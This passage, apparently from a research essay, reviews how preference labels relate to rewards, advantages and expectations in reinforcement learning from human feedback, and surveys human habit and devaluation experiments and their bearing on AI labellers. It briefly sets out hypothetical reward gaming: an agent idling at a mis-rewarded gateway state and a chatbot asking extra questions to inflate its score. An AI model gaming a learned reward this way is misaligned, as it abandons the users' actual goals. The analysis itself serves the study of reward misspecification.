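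Roadworks now lengthen the park route to 9 steps. One learner has stored the cost per step and the other has stored the advantages. If the second learner treats the new park steps like the old ones, the totals are:

| | Park | Canal | Route chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step costs, before roadworks | −3 | −5 | Park |
| Stored advantages, before roadworks | 0 | −2 | Park |
| Step costs, after roadworks | −9 | −5 | Canal |
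| Stored advantages, after roadworks | 0 | −2 | Park |

The correct advantages are now −4 for the park and 0 for the canal, but the second learner would need new labels to learn them. It behaves like a rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation. This apparent habit comes entirely from what the learner stored, because the labeller was goal-directed and would have picked the canal as soon as they heard about the roadworks.

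The parallel with devaluation is inexact, because the roadworks change how to reach the house, not what reaching it is worth. If the user decided long walks were good, the stored penalty for each step would be out of date too.

A learner that has a map and assumes the labels compare regrets can recover the penalty per step from the same labels. Turning towards the canal is worse by 2, and the canal route is 2 steps longer, so the penalty must be 1 per step. But this only works if the labeller was thinking of the same map.

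### Separating goals from beliefs

Suppose the labeller wrongly believes that the canal route takes 1 step. They will choose the canal and rate the park 2 lower. If a learner is given the real lengths, 3 steps for the park and 5 for the canal, and is built on the assumption that the labeller knows them too, it will assign each step a reward of +1. The labeller's mistake about distance will then be recorded as a preference for longer routes.

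Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose to avoid this by assuming bootstrapped return and learning both the reward $r$ and the labeller's expectations $V$. The false belief about the canal should then end up in $V$, which developers can discard while keeping $r$. The labels can separate the two because clips that end in the same place have the same expected future, so the choice between them depends only on reward. Choices between clips that end in different places then provide information about $V$.

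They prove that any pair of functions that fits all of a labeller's preferences between clips contains a reward that matches the labeller's real goals. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- Some reward function, defined over states and actions, represents what the labeller wants from whole futures.
- The labeller prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They imagine every future using the same beliefs about how the agent will act and how the environment works, and they expect the effects of any one clip to fade eventually.

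A labeller's beliefs may be false, but they must be consistent. The basic model does not cover a labeller who learns something about the environment from watching a clip. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the reward depends only on a state that the learner can observe, which they describe as a strong assumption.

They tested the method on two simulated labellers who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one edge and reappear at the opposite edge, and so rated all the corners highly. The method recovered the same reward from both labellers. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the grid had only 25 cells. That is about eight times as many choices as the delivery experiment collected from people. The method learned faster when both clips ended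 in the same place. The simulated labellers chose exactly as the method assumes, which real people won't.

It is fairly safe for a learner to assume that labellers compare bootstrapped return, even when they don't. If they compare partial return, the learner can still find the right reward by setting $V$ to 0 everywhere. If they compare regret and understand the environment correctly, it learns the advantages, which are enough to choose the right behaviour in that environment. But if they compare regret and misunderstand the environment, the learner can't reliably recover their goals under any of the three assumptions. This could be a problem in practice, since the preferences of participants in the delivery experiment were about halfway to regret comparisons.

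The method might also filter out some habits. If a labeller has an outdated cached value for clips that end near a certain landmark, that value would go into $V$ along with the false beliefs. A habit of picking clips for what happens during them, such as smooth driving, would still go into the reward.

The opposite mistake is to assume that labellers compare partial return when they actually compare bootstrapped return. This can be much worse than mistaking advantage for reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the learner learns the labeller's expectations instead of the reward. It then treats states that are only a means to something good as good in themselves.

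Their example has three places, and the numbers here are invented for illustration. An agent waits about 98 steps in an ordinary place, spends one step at a gateway with a reward of −1, and then collects a prize of 100 before starting again. This earns about 1 per step on average. If the learned reward gives the gateway +5 instead of −1, repeating the cycle earns about 1.05 per step, but standing still at the gateway earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there and never collects another prize.

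An advantage would not cause this, because it compares each action with the best one available in the same state. Waiting at the gateway delays the prize, so it has a negative advantage. Subtracting the value of the starting state prevents the problem, but the delivery participants gave that term only about half the weight that regret requires. Labels from people may therefore lie between the harmless case and the harmful one.

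### What carries over to single answers

When labellers compare two answers to the same request, both answers start from the same state, so its value cancels. If the conversation ends with those answers, all three accounts reduce to $r_A - r_B$, the difference in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to train people to follow a chosen account. They likewise say that the differences between accounts effectively disappear in most language-model training, and they know of no wide use of preferences over multi-turn conversations. For similar reasons, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels for complete runs instead of short clips, for which partial return would not match human judgements.

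A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, but the tokens don't count as later steps here because, as Knox and colleagues point out, the user responds only to the finished answer.

The accounts again imply different choices if the user replies. Suppose a request is unclear. The chatbot can guess, which is worth 3 to the user and ends the conversation, or ask a question, which is worth 0 in itself but leads to an answer worth 5. A labeller who compares partial return picks the guess, while one who compares regret or bootstrapped return picks the question.

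Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn and ignore later turns. Knox and colleagues note that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation. If the score is an advantage, which already takes the future into account, this training makes sense, and the chatbot in the example would correctly ask its question.

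The same scores could cause problems if developers used them to train a chatbot over whole conversations. If the reward model scored a question by the answer it leads to, the chatbot could raise its total score by asking more questions. The labels would not rule this out, because they only determine score differences between responses to the same request.

A labeller's beliefs about the future matter even when the user never replies. A labeller who picks bulleted instructions for resetting a router expects them to help the user after the conversation. That expectation is part of $r$. Marklund and Van Roy's method cannot remove it, because the method relies on clips that show outcomes as well as actions, and a labeller who reads two answers doesn't see whether either one got the router working.

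## Devaluation experiments with people

Researchers use gentler methods to devalue outcomes for people, since they can't give volunteers lithium chloride to make them dislike a food. Some let people eat one food until they no longer want it. Others tell people that something they have been earning has lost its value. Much as in the test with rats, people can still perform the action but no longer see what it earns.

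### Eating until the food loses its appeal

In *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007), 19 people in a brain scanner learned which actions brought them tomato juice, chocolate milk or orange juice. They then drank one of these until they wanted no more, and chose between the same actions again without getting any drinks. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, differed strongly depending on whether people chose the action for the devalued drink. The study did not examine how habits form.

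Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), were the first to report that practice can make people's actions habitual by this test. Hungry volunteers saw one of two abstract patterns for 20 to 40 seconds at a time. Each pattern was paired with one key and one snack, either M&Ms or corn chips, and people could press the key as often as they liked. A snack became available every 10 seconds on average, and the next press earned it. People ate the snacks they had earned after the session. One group practised for two 8-minute sessions on one day, while the other had twelve sessions over three days.

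Afterwards everyone ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, then went back into the scanner for a three-minute test in which no snacks appeared. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it about as much as for the other one. Both groups' ratings of the eaten snack had fallen by similar amounts, so the difference probably didn't come from a weaker devaluation in the three-day group. But the analysis included only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other.

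### Announcing that an outcome is worthless

The slips-of-action task is the most common test that devalues outcomes by instruction. People first learn which key to press for each of several pictures and what each press earns. The experimenters then tell them that some of these outcomes are now worthless, and show the pictures again in quick succession. People should press only for the pictures that lead to a valuable outcome, and pressing for a worthless one is called a slip of action.

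A labeller who changes their mind has to pick the other answer, rather than just hold back a press. An experiment by Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, comes closer to that choice. Fifty-nine people learned to play eight slot machines with two levers each. The correct lever paid out a chip showing a house or a face, which the casino exchanged for 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Each pull cost 5 dollars, which the machine refunded if the lever was wrong. Later, the experimenters announced that counterfeit chips of one kind, say houses, were circulating, and that the casino would not exchange house chips for now. At a machine that paid out houses, the best choice was now the lever that people had learned to avoid. Stein and colleagues excluded two people from the analysis of the devaluation trials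 because they mostly did nothing on them and had probably misunderstood the instruction.

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026), people freely swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold or silver coins, in 20 blocks of about a minute or less. The experimenters then announced that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, so those coins no longer counted. In the final test, people swiped in either direction for 90 seconds without seeing any coins. A fully goal-directed person would make every swipe for the coin that still counted, while someone who ignored the change would split their swipes evenly.

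The results clustered around these two patterns. With a cut-off at about 65% of swipes for the valuable coin, 95 of the 199 people (144 healthy adults and 55 psychiatric patients) counted as habitual. Johri and colleagues had checked that people took in the announcement. Before the test, everyone had 10 seconds to take ten coins from a grid of both kinds, and the researchers excluded anyone who took fewer than eight valuable ones.

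Some of the 95 may still have forgotten which swipe earned which coin. People who remembered this in a later quiz were more likely to be goal-directed, but nobody was excluded for failing it. Random swiping also produces an even split. Because everyone had the same amount of training, the experiment can't show whether practice made anyone habitual.

### The dispute over training

If habits grow with repetition, people should adjust less to devaluation the more they have practised. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to show this, in two avoidance tasks, a slips-of-action task and two replications of the snack experiment.

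In the first avoidance task, 74 students pressed a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to one wrist or the other. One group had 2 practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. They delivered no shocks to the other wrist either, but did not say so. Continuing to press the pedal for the disconnected wrist would suggest a habit. Longer practice should have made this more common, but it did not. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* likewise reports that five times as much avoidance training, all in one session, made no difference.

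De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people in total would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original snack experiment. They used at least 24 per group, enough to detect an effect about half as large with the same reliability. Their failures to find the effect are therefore evidence against a large effect, at least in the snack task, but not against a small one.

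Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with five samples. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 306 people. In all five samples, people cut back more on the devalued snack than on the other one. The amount of training did not significantly change this in any sample.

That looks like goal-directed behaviour throughout, but Pool and colleagues noticed that a minority produced most of the average effect. They gave each person an adaptation index,

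$$(\text{valued}_{\text{after}} - \text{valued}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{devalued}_{\text{after}} - \text{devalued}_{\text{before}})$$

where each term is the rate of pressing for one snack before or after the devaluation. A high number means that the person cut back mainly on the devalued snack, and a number near 0 means that they treated both alike. A statistical analysis divided the sample into 94 people who adjusted and 212 who adjusted little or not at all. The proportions were similar after short and long training. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may create habits so quickly that most people already have them after one day, which leaves little for further practice to change.

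They also looked at 199 people who had filled in questionnaires. Longer training did seem to produce habits in people with little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people were already insensitive to devaluation after one day of training. The finding was exploratory, and a later study of 105 people, described below, did not reproduce it.

### A game played over days

Pressing keys in a laboratory for an hour and a half gives people little practice for forming a habit. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment to people's own phones. Players could open a game app at any time to search for gold on a distant planet. Each visit took about 10 seconds and cost 1 unit of gold. On average, one visit in three yielded 15 units, which the researchers later converted into money.

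On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, the app announced on the fifth visit that the warehouse was full and could store no more gold until the next day. Any further visit that day only cost gold. For comparison, on the days before and after, the app announced that the warehouse was half full, so gold still counted. Clouds hid the search results on all three days, so players couldn't learn from them.

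Players with longer training reduced their visits less. In the fitted model, visits fell from the previous day by about 88% in the short-training group and by about 77% and 72% in the two long-training groups. Even after ten days of training, players stopped making most of their visits.

This result is less secure than it looks. Gera and colleagues' preregistered statistical model didn't fit the data, so they replaced it with one that did. They had also preregistered a score for how far each person adjusted, where 1 means no visits after the announcement. The average score barely differed between short training (0.47) and long training (0.45). The check on whether people had understood the devaluation was weak too. Players could pay to grab gold in a cave right after the announcement, and they grabbed less when the warehouse was full. But some thought the cave had nothing to do with the warehouse,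 and a few grabbed worthless gold because it was fun.

Gera and colleagues think their game worked partly because it trained only one action for one outcome. Most earlier experiments with people trained two actions for two outcomes, which may have kept participants goal-directed, like the animals that Drummond and Niv describe.

### When the devaluation doesn't work

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that most people's key-pressing became habitual after one day. They argue that habits are useful in stable situations, and that a system that formed them after one short session would often make the wrong behaviour habitual. Even if habits did form that quickly, three days of practice should strengthen them, and a good test should detect the increase.

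Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think most of the supposedly habitual people still wanted the snack. Participants didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later. They might also have stopped eating before they were full, to finish the experiment sooner or to avoid looking greedy, or kept pressing because they had nothing else to do. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just had their fill of tobacco kept responding to cues for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues attribute this to the smokers knowing they would want cigarettes again.

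To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. Of the 123 students who completed the experiment, they excluded 16 who couldn't say which pattern went with which reward. The remaining 107 had practised for two blocks in one day or twelve blocks over three days. A message then told them that there was a crisis and that acquiring gold would now lose them money. The students rated how pleasant they found each reward and went back to pressing keys, without seeing any rewards.

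Most people now adjusted. The same kind of statistical analysis put 71 people in the sensitive group and 36 in the insensitive one, and most of those 36 also cut back somewhat on the devalued reward. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single group, so this part of their prediction failed. More practice did not make people more habitual. The sensitive group included 77% of the people with long training and 56% of those with short training. If one day had already produced full-strength habits, the two percentages should have been about equal.

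They then checked whether people adjusted less if the devaluation had worked less well on them. In their own data, the gap between a person's ratings of the two rewards correlated with the adaptation index at 0.32. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed two other datasets using the change in how pleasant people found each snack. The correlation was 0.20 in the multi-laboratory data and 0.28 in another replication of the snack experiment, run in a brain scanner. The change in hunger did not predict behaviour in either dataset.

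These correlations are weak and leave most of the differences between people unexplained, though crude ratings may hide a stronger relationship. The comparison with the snack experiments is also hard to interpret, because money replaced food, an announcement replaced a meal, and the outcome became harmful instead of merely unwanted. A loss gives people a stronger reason to stop, which could override a habit that a worthless snack would have revealed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that a control group with the original procedure would have helped. Their interpretation also fits poorly with the coin experiment by Johri and colleagues, in which nearly half of the participants failed to adjust even though they had shown that they knew which coin was worthless.

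The adaptation index has a fault too, because it depends on how fast a person pressed before the devaluation. Suppose one person presses each key 0.2 times a second before the devaluation, then stops pressing for the devalued reward and keeps the same rate for the other. Their index is 0.2. Another person presses each key 4 times a second and slows to 2 for the devalued reward, which gives an index of 2. The first person has adjusted completely and the second only halfway, but the first looks far more habitual. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their data who never pressed for the devalued reward and were still classified as insensitive.

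Here are the main comparisons of short and long training:

| Study | People | Short training | Long training | Less adjustment after long training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricomi and colleagues | 31 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions | Yes |
| De Wit and colleagues, shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | No |
| Pool and colleagues | 306 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions | No |
| Gera and colleagues | 133 | Devaluation on day 3 | Devaluation on day 10 | Yes for visits, no for individual scores |
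| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 107 | 2 blocks | 12 blocks | No |

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend several checks for future experiments:

- Make the outcome actually bad, for example by turning a gain into a loss.
- Measure whether the devaluation worked for each person, not just on average, and use this in the analysis.
- Make sure that people have no other reason to keep going.
- Limit the time or attention that people have for the test, and preferably make them give a different response instead of just holding back.

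The last check matters because people with time to think can override a habit. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, extra practice biased people's early responses, but this bias had mostly disappeared two seconds later. The people who adjusted in the snack and money experiments may therefore have formed habits and suppressed them.

### Putting labellers through the test

None of these experiments involved people who label AI outputs, but the design carries over fairly directly. For a labeller who picks bulleted instructions for resetting a router, the outcome is a page that the user can scan while working. A company could devalue that outcome by announcing that a phone will read all answers to how-to questions aloud, so nobody will see the page. It should leave another kind of request unchanged, such as questions about which product to buy, with answers still shown on a screen.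 These requests would serve as the control, as the second snack did.

One group of new labellers might first make 200 comparisons and another 5,000, with reviewers giving both groups feedback on their picks. After the announcement, both groups would judge new pairs without feedback, including reviewer comments, agreement scores and changes in pay, until the test is over. The two responses in each pair should be equally good apart from their layout, because otherwise labellers may have sound reasons to pick the one with bullets anyway.

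Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups picked bullets 85% of the time before the announcement. Afterwards, on how-to questions, the group with little practice picks them 20% of the time and the group with a lot of practice 45%. A third group, hired after the change and given only the new instruction, picks them 18% of the time, which shows how often people pick bullets for listeners when they have no old habit to overcome. The group with a lot of practice is 27 points above this rate, and the group with little practice is only 2 points above it. That difference would be good evidence that practice had produced a habit.

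The 45% would be much harder to interpret without the comparison between amounts of practice. De Wit and colleagues point out that a failure to adjust can come from weak goal-directed control as well as from a strong habit. Some labellers may be bad at working out what a listener needs, even if they have produced few labels.

The coin grid suggests a way to identify labellers who look habitual only because they misunderstood the new instruction. Before the test, the experimenters could ask whether the company now wants a reader to find each step at a glance or a listener to follow along without looking. They should also ask which layout is easier to follow by ear. A labeller who thinks bullets help listeners is mistaken about the layout's effect, like someone who has forgotten which swipe earns silver.

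Experimenters could check for forgetting by asking both questions again at the end. A reminder on every screen would prevent forgetting, but Gera and colleagues warn that such reminders can hide the habit the test is meant to detect by prompting people to think about their goal.

The old goal may also still partly apply. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* makes this point about experiments that weaken the link between an action and its reward without breaking it. If pressing a key still makes a reward more likely, even if only by half as much as before, and pressing has no downside, a goal-directed person should keep pressing. A labeller might likewise suspect that some listeners will glance at the screen, or that the company will reuse the answers on its website. Picking bullets would then still serve a purpose, like earning a snack to eat later.

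The experimenters could close this gap by making bullets harmful, for instance by telling labellers that the phone reads out "asterisk" before every step. They could also fine labellers for picking bullets, but labellers who then switched might be protecting their pay rather than thinking about the listener.

Any change of instructions may also slow people down or put them off the work. If the experimenters counted labels per hour, they could mistake a general slowdown for an adjustment to the new goal. With forced choices, a bored labeller may click at random, picking bullets 50% of the time, down from 85%, and appear to have partly adjusted. But random clicking would also lower the share of bullets on product questions, where nothing has changed. The experimenters should therefore measure how much further the share falls on how-to questions than on product questions.

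The announcement tells labellers that something has changed and gives them a reason to stop and think, which better checks won't fix. In ordinary work, they may judge hundreds of similar pairs without such a prompt. A test could instead put the change in the request itself, for example by having the user mention in passing that a phone will read the answer aloud. This is closer to ordinary labelling, but some labellers will skim past the remark. Asking them after each pick whether the user was reading or listening would identify those who missed it, though they would probably start looking for it after the first few questions.

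## Model-based and model-free learning in human experiments

Devaluation experiments usually change an outcome's value once, after training. Other experiments change it slightly on every trial and use a few hundred choices to estimate how much each person relies on planning and on cached values. Many researchers treat reliance on cached values as a measure of habit, but this would be the wrong measure if habits are value-free.

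### The two-step task

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a game in a brain scanner, making two choices per round. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. They then chose one option from the pair they reached and either won money or got nothing. The 70% and 30% probabilities stayed fixed, while each final option's chance of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

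Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink pair of options and symbol B to a blue pair. The numbers here are invented. A player estimates that the better option in each pair wins half the time and the worse one 30% of the time, and has a cached value of 0.5 for both A and B. The player picks A, gets the blue pair instead of the usual pink one, chooses the better blue option and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, the estimate for that blue option rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

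A model-free learner also raises the cached value of A to 0.7, because picking A ended in a win, and so picks A again. A model-based learner combines the new estimate for blue with the map of what leads where:

$$Q_{MB}(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

$$Q_{MB}(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

A model-based learner switches to B, because B leads to the blue pair more often. Repeating the first choice after a win that followed a rare transition therefore suggests model-free learning.

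To allow for a mixture, Daw and colleagues gave each symbol a weighted combination of the two values,

$$Q(A) = \omega\,Q_{MB}(A) + (1-\omega)\,Q_{MF}(A)$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of planning. (It runs the opposite way to the $w$ used earlier for the weight of habit.) In the example, after the player has picked A, these are A's leads over B:

| What happened after picking A | Cached values | Planning | Combined, $\omega = 0.39$ |
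| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual pair, win | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Usual pair, no win | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Unusual pair, win | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Unusual pair, no win | −0.20 | +0.08 | −0.09 |

The participants' choices resembled the pattern in the last column. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if the win followed a rare transition. The median weight was 0.39 for planning and 0.61 for cached values. This doesn't mean that people planned 39% of their choices. In the example, a player would need an $\omega$ above about 0.71 before a win on the unusual pair made B the better option. Participants varied a lot. Of the 17, 14 showed a clear effect of winning, 10 showed a clear sign of planning, and 7 showed both.

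Participants also tended to repeat their first choice from the previous round, whatever had happened in that round. Daw and colleagues modeled this as a bonus for repetition, separate from the model-based and model-free values.

A labeller could also have to work out what earned a reward. Suppose a labeller picks a bulleted answer about a router, and a reviewer approves the choice because the answer names the right router model. A model-free labeller would become more inclined to pick bulleted answers, while one who understood the reason for the approval would check the router model next time.

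In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum tended to follow the difference between the reward people got and the reward they expected. Researchers had assumed that these expectations came from model-free learning alone, but Daw and colleagues found that they also reflected planning, more so in people who planned more. They suggested that planning might help train cached values, so that people could later act on the results of a plan without planning again. Other researchers dispute the imaging result, and the sample was small, at 17 people. But if planning does help train cached values, a labeller's quick choice could draw on careful thinking done weeks earlier.

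### When people plan

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews several theories of how the brain decides between planning and cached values. In an early theory, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Cached values are unreliable at first but improve with experience, while planning is always limited by how much a person can compute. Practice should therefore shift control towards cached values, which would explain why overtrained rats persist with a learned action. In a related theory, the brain tracks how accurate each system's recent predictions have been.

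Kool and colleagues think people also weigh effort, planning when it earns enough extra reward to justify the work. The original two-step task is a poor test of this because planning barely increases reward. In simulations of 1,000 learners, those who planned more did not earn more, and among 197 people the correlation between planning and earnings was only 0.10. One reason is that a single win or loss reveals little about an option whose chance of reward keeps drifting.

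They therefore used a version in which every first choice led to a known place and the final choice earned a number of points. Each round began on one of two screens, both offering routes to the same two places. A planner could apply what they had learned from one screen to the other, while a model-free learner had to learn each screen separately. In this version, people who planned more earned more points, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 people.

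In the next experiment, some rounds were worth five times as much, and people knew this before they chose. They planned more on these rounds, but only in the version of the task where planning earned more reward. Theories based on accuracy alone don't predict this, since a bigger prize doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate. A general tendency to try harder when the stakes are high doesn't explain it either, because people didn't plan more on the high-stakes rounds of the original task. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) also reported in *When models matter* that people adjust their use of planning to the demands of the environment.

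If labellers weigh effort in the same way, higher pay would make them think more about the user only if doing so made them more likely to earn it. If the answer key usually marks the longer answer as better, labellers might earn just as much by choosing based on length.

### Planning with the wrong map

Someone who plans from a mistaken idea of the task can look like a model-free learner. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, tested this possibility by rewriting the instructions as a story that explained the rare transitions. Twenty-one people played a version about magic carpets, and another 24 played one about spaceships.

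The idea came out of a failed study of habits, according to an essay with the same title, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. Rewards in that study had some negative effects that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, and the researchers concluded that people had misunderstood the task. They expected better instructions to clear up the confusion, but were surprised when the evidence of model-free learning disappeared as well. In the full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) conclude that people given more detailed instructions make mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

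A planner with a wrong map could mislead an analyst. Suppose the player in the example lands on the blue pair after picking A and wrongly concludes that the symbols have swapped destinations. After a win, this player calculates 0.64 for A and 0.56 for B, and picks A again. After no win, the values are 0.36 and 0.44, and the player switches to B. In both cases the player chooses as someone relying on cached values would, despite having planned every choice. Hare and Feher da Silva showed in simulations that a planner with the wrong map can look like a mixture of the two kinds of learner, and they found signs of such mistaken maps when they reanalysed data from earlier studies.

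Researchers can also mistake model-free learning for planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that after fairly small changes to the task design, a purely model-free learner can produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning.

Clearer instructions may have removed a confusion, but they may also have encouraged people to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have, so the experiment can't show that people never use cached values. Confusion alone also can't easily explain the effect of higher stakes. The stakes changed at random from round to round, and a person's map should be just as wrong on a round worth five times as much. Something besides the map must therefore have changed, although people may simply have concentrated harder on remembering recent payoffs.

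### Do the tests measure the same thing?

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) accept that the distinction between model-based and model-free learning has been productive, but argue that neither is a single process. To plan, a person has to identify the goal, search for a way to reach it and then act on the result. A failure at any of these steps can look like model-free learning, while someone who relies on cached values but has a good memory for context can appear to be planning. A simple rule held in memory, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, can also be mistaken for the use of cached values.

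If habits were the same as model-free learning, people who relied more on cached values in the two-step task should adjust less after devaluation. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, gave 28 people both the two-step task and a slips-of-action task in which they opened boxes to earn points. The researchers excluded three people from the comparison because they seemed not to have followed the task.

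Among the other 25, those whose choices followed model-based values more closely also adjusted better to devaluation, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for model-free values was 0.17, which was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted.

People who planned more responded more often to boxes that still had value (a correlation of 0.48), but they did not make significantly fewer slips towards worthless ones (−0.12). Visual short-term memory seemed to account for part of the link with planning. With only 25 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between model-free learning and slips. It gives some support to treating planning and goal-directed choice as related, but none to treating model-free learning as habit.

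Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared six tasks meant to measure habits, including two devaluation tasks and a version of the two-step task. They found no evidence that the different approaches measured the same thing, and no association between the task results and the habits people reported in everyday life.

Kool and colleagues defend the usual practice of equating model-free learning with habit by arguing that cached values, like habits, are inflexible. They also cite a study by Gillan and colleagues that combined a two-step task with devaluation. According to Sjoerds and colleagues, people who planned more in the two-step task were less likely to respond habitually after devaluation. This is good evidence that planning protects against habits, but the habits themselves could still be value-free.

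The two-step task may also be poorly suited to studying habits. Its payoffs keep changing, which should discourage habits from forming, and Daw and colleagues found no significant trend towards habit over the session. This could explain the lack of correlation with slips of action. It would also mean that the weight on cached values in this task measures something other than an established habit.

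### Repetition without values

Miller and colleagues instead place both model-based and model-free learning in a goal-directed system that uses values, and treat habits as a separate system that only tracks repetition. They base this division on evidence from the brain. Researchers can make animals more habitual or more goal-directed by switching off different brain regions, but model-based and model-free learning seem to use largely the same circuits, mostly ones involved in goal-directed behaviour.

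On this view, researchers using the two-step task may have used the wrong measure of habit. The effect of winning would reflect the goal-directed system, and habit would be the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of reward, which Daw and colleagues had included as a side effect. Miller and colleagues show that their model of value-free habits produces such repetition. But people might also repeat their last choice to save effort, so repetition alone isn't enough to identify a habit.

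Nebe and colleagues tested the effect of repetition more directly. In one task they varied how often people chose an option independently of its value, and in another they gave no external reward. Choosing an option more often during training led to stronger habits in the later test. These habits were largely unrelated to the value-based measures.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) is the most detailed challenge to cached values. Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 people in total, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned which of three keys was correct for each picture. The feedback was always truthful, and each picture appeared about 10 to 15 times. Each block contained two to six pictures. People can hold the answers for two pictures in working memory, the small amount of information a person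 keeps actively in mind, but they usually can't do so for six. Any slower kind of learning should therefore become visible in the larger blocks.

Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from negative feedback should usually make new mistakes on the one they have pressed less often. People did this in blocks with few pictures. In blocks with six pictures, this preference disappeared in four of the five datasets with such blocks. In two datasets, mistakes late in the largest blocks were more often repeats of earlier ones. Random pressing would not explain why the preference disappeared, because enough of it to hide the preference would also have made people much worse at the task.

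Models that combined working memory with cached values could not reproduce these mistakes. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever key a person presses for a picture, right or wrong:

$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\,(1 - H)$$

Here $H$ is the strength of the link between the picture and the key, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which may be lower after mistakes. The rule for updating a cached value is the same, except that the reward $r$ replaces the 1. If $H$ and the cached value both start at 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.1, three presses of a wrong key lower the cached value to 0.24 but raise $H$ to 0.51.

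On its own, this habit process never learns which key is right, and it performed at chance when Collins simulated it in a simple game with two options. When working memory guided half of the decision, the simulated learner picked the better option more often. The habit process copied those picks, and the result looked much like learning from reward. In an ordinary experiment with two options, an analyst could easily mistake such a habit for a cached value.

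The seventh dataset came from 34 people who received misleading feedback on some trials, which should make averaging rewards over time more useful. The model with working memory and habit still fitted best. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* partly supports this account with data from a game with four options. People seemed to overwrite the value of the option they had just chosen with its latest reward, as if from memory, instead of adjusting it gradually. The values of the other options did change gradually, so these results don't justify rejecting slow value learning entirely. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), including Daw and Miller, also question the standard models in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*.

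Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out cached values. A model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted these data worse than the model without cached values. Cached values might matter more in other tasks, and some other form of reward learning might explain the mistakes. A large body of evidence also links dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to learning from reward. Pressing keys in response to pictures for a few minutes is also very different from comparing chatbot answers over several months. Still, the evidence that repetition alone can build a habit now seems stronger than the evidence that habits consist of cached values.

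### What a habitual label would record

If habits do not encode values, the habitual part of a preference label reflects past choices and adds no information about what an answer is worth. Suppose a labeller thinks carefully about the first 200 pairs, usually picks the bulleted answer, and then judges another 800 by habit. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to these labels treats them as 1,000 judgements, but the last 800, however consistent, add no evidence that bullets help anybody.

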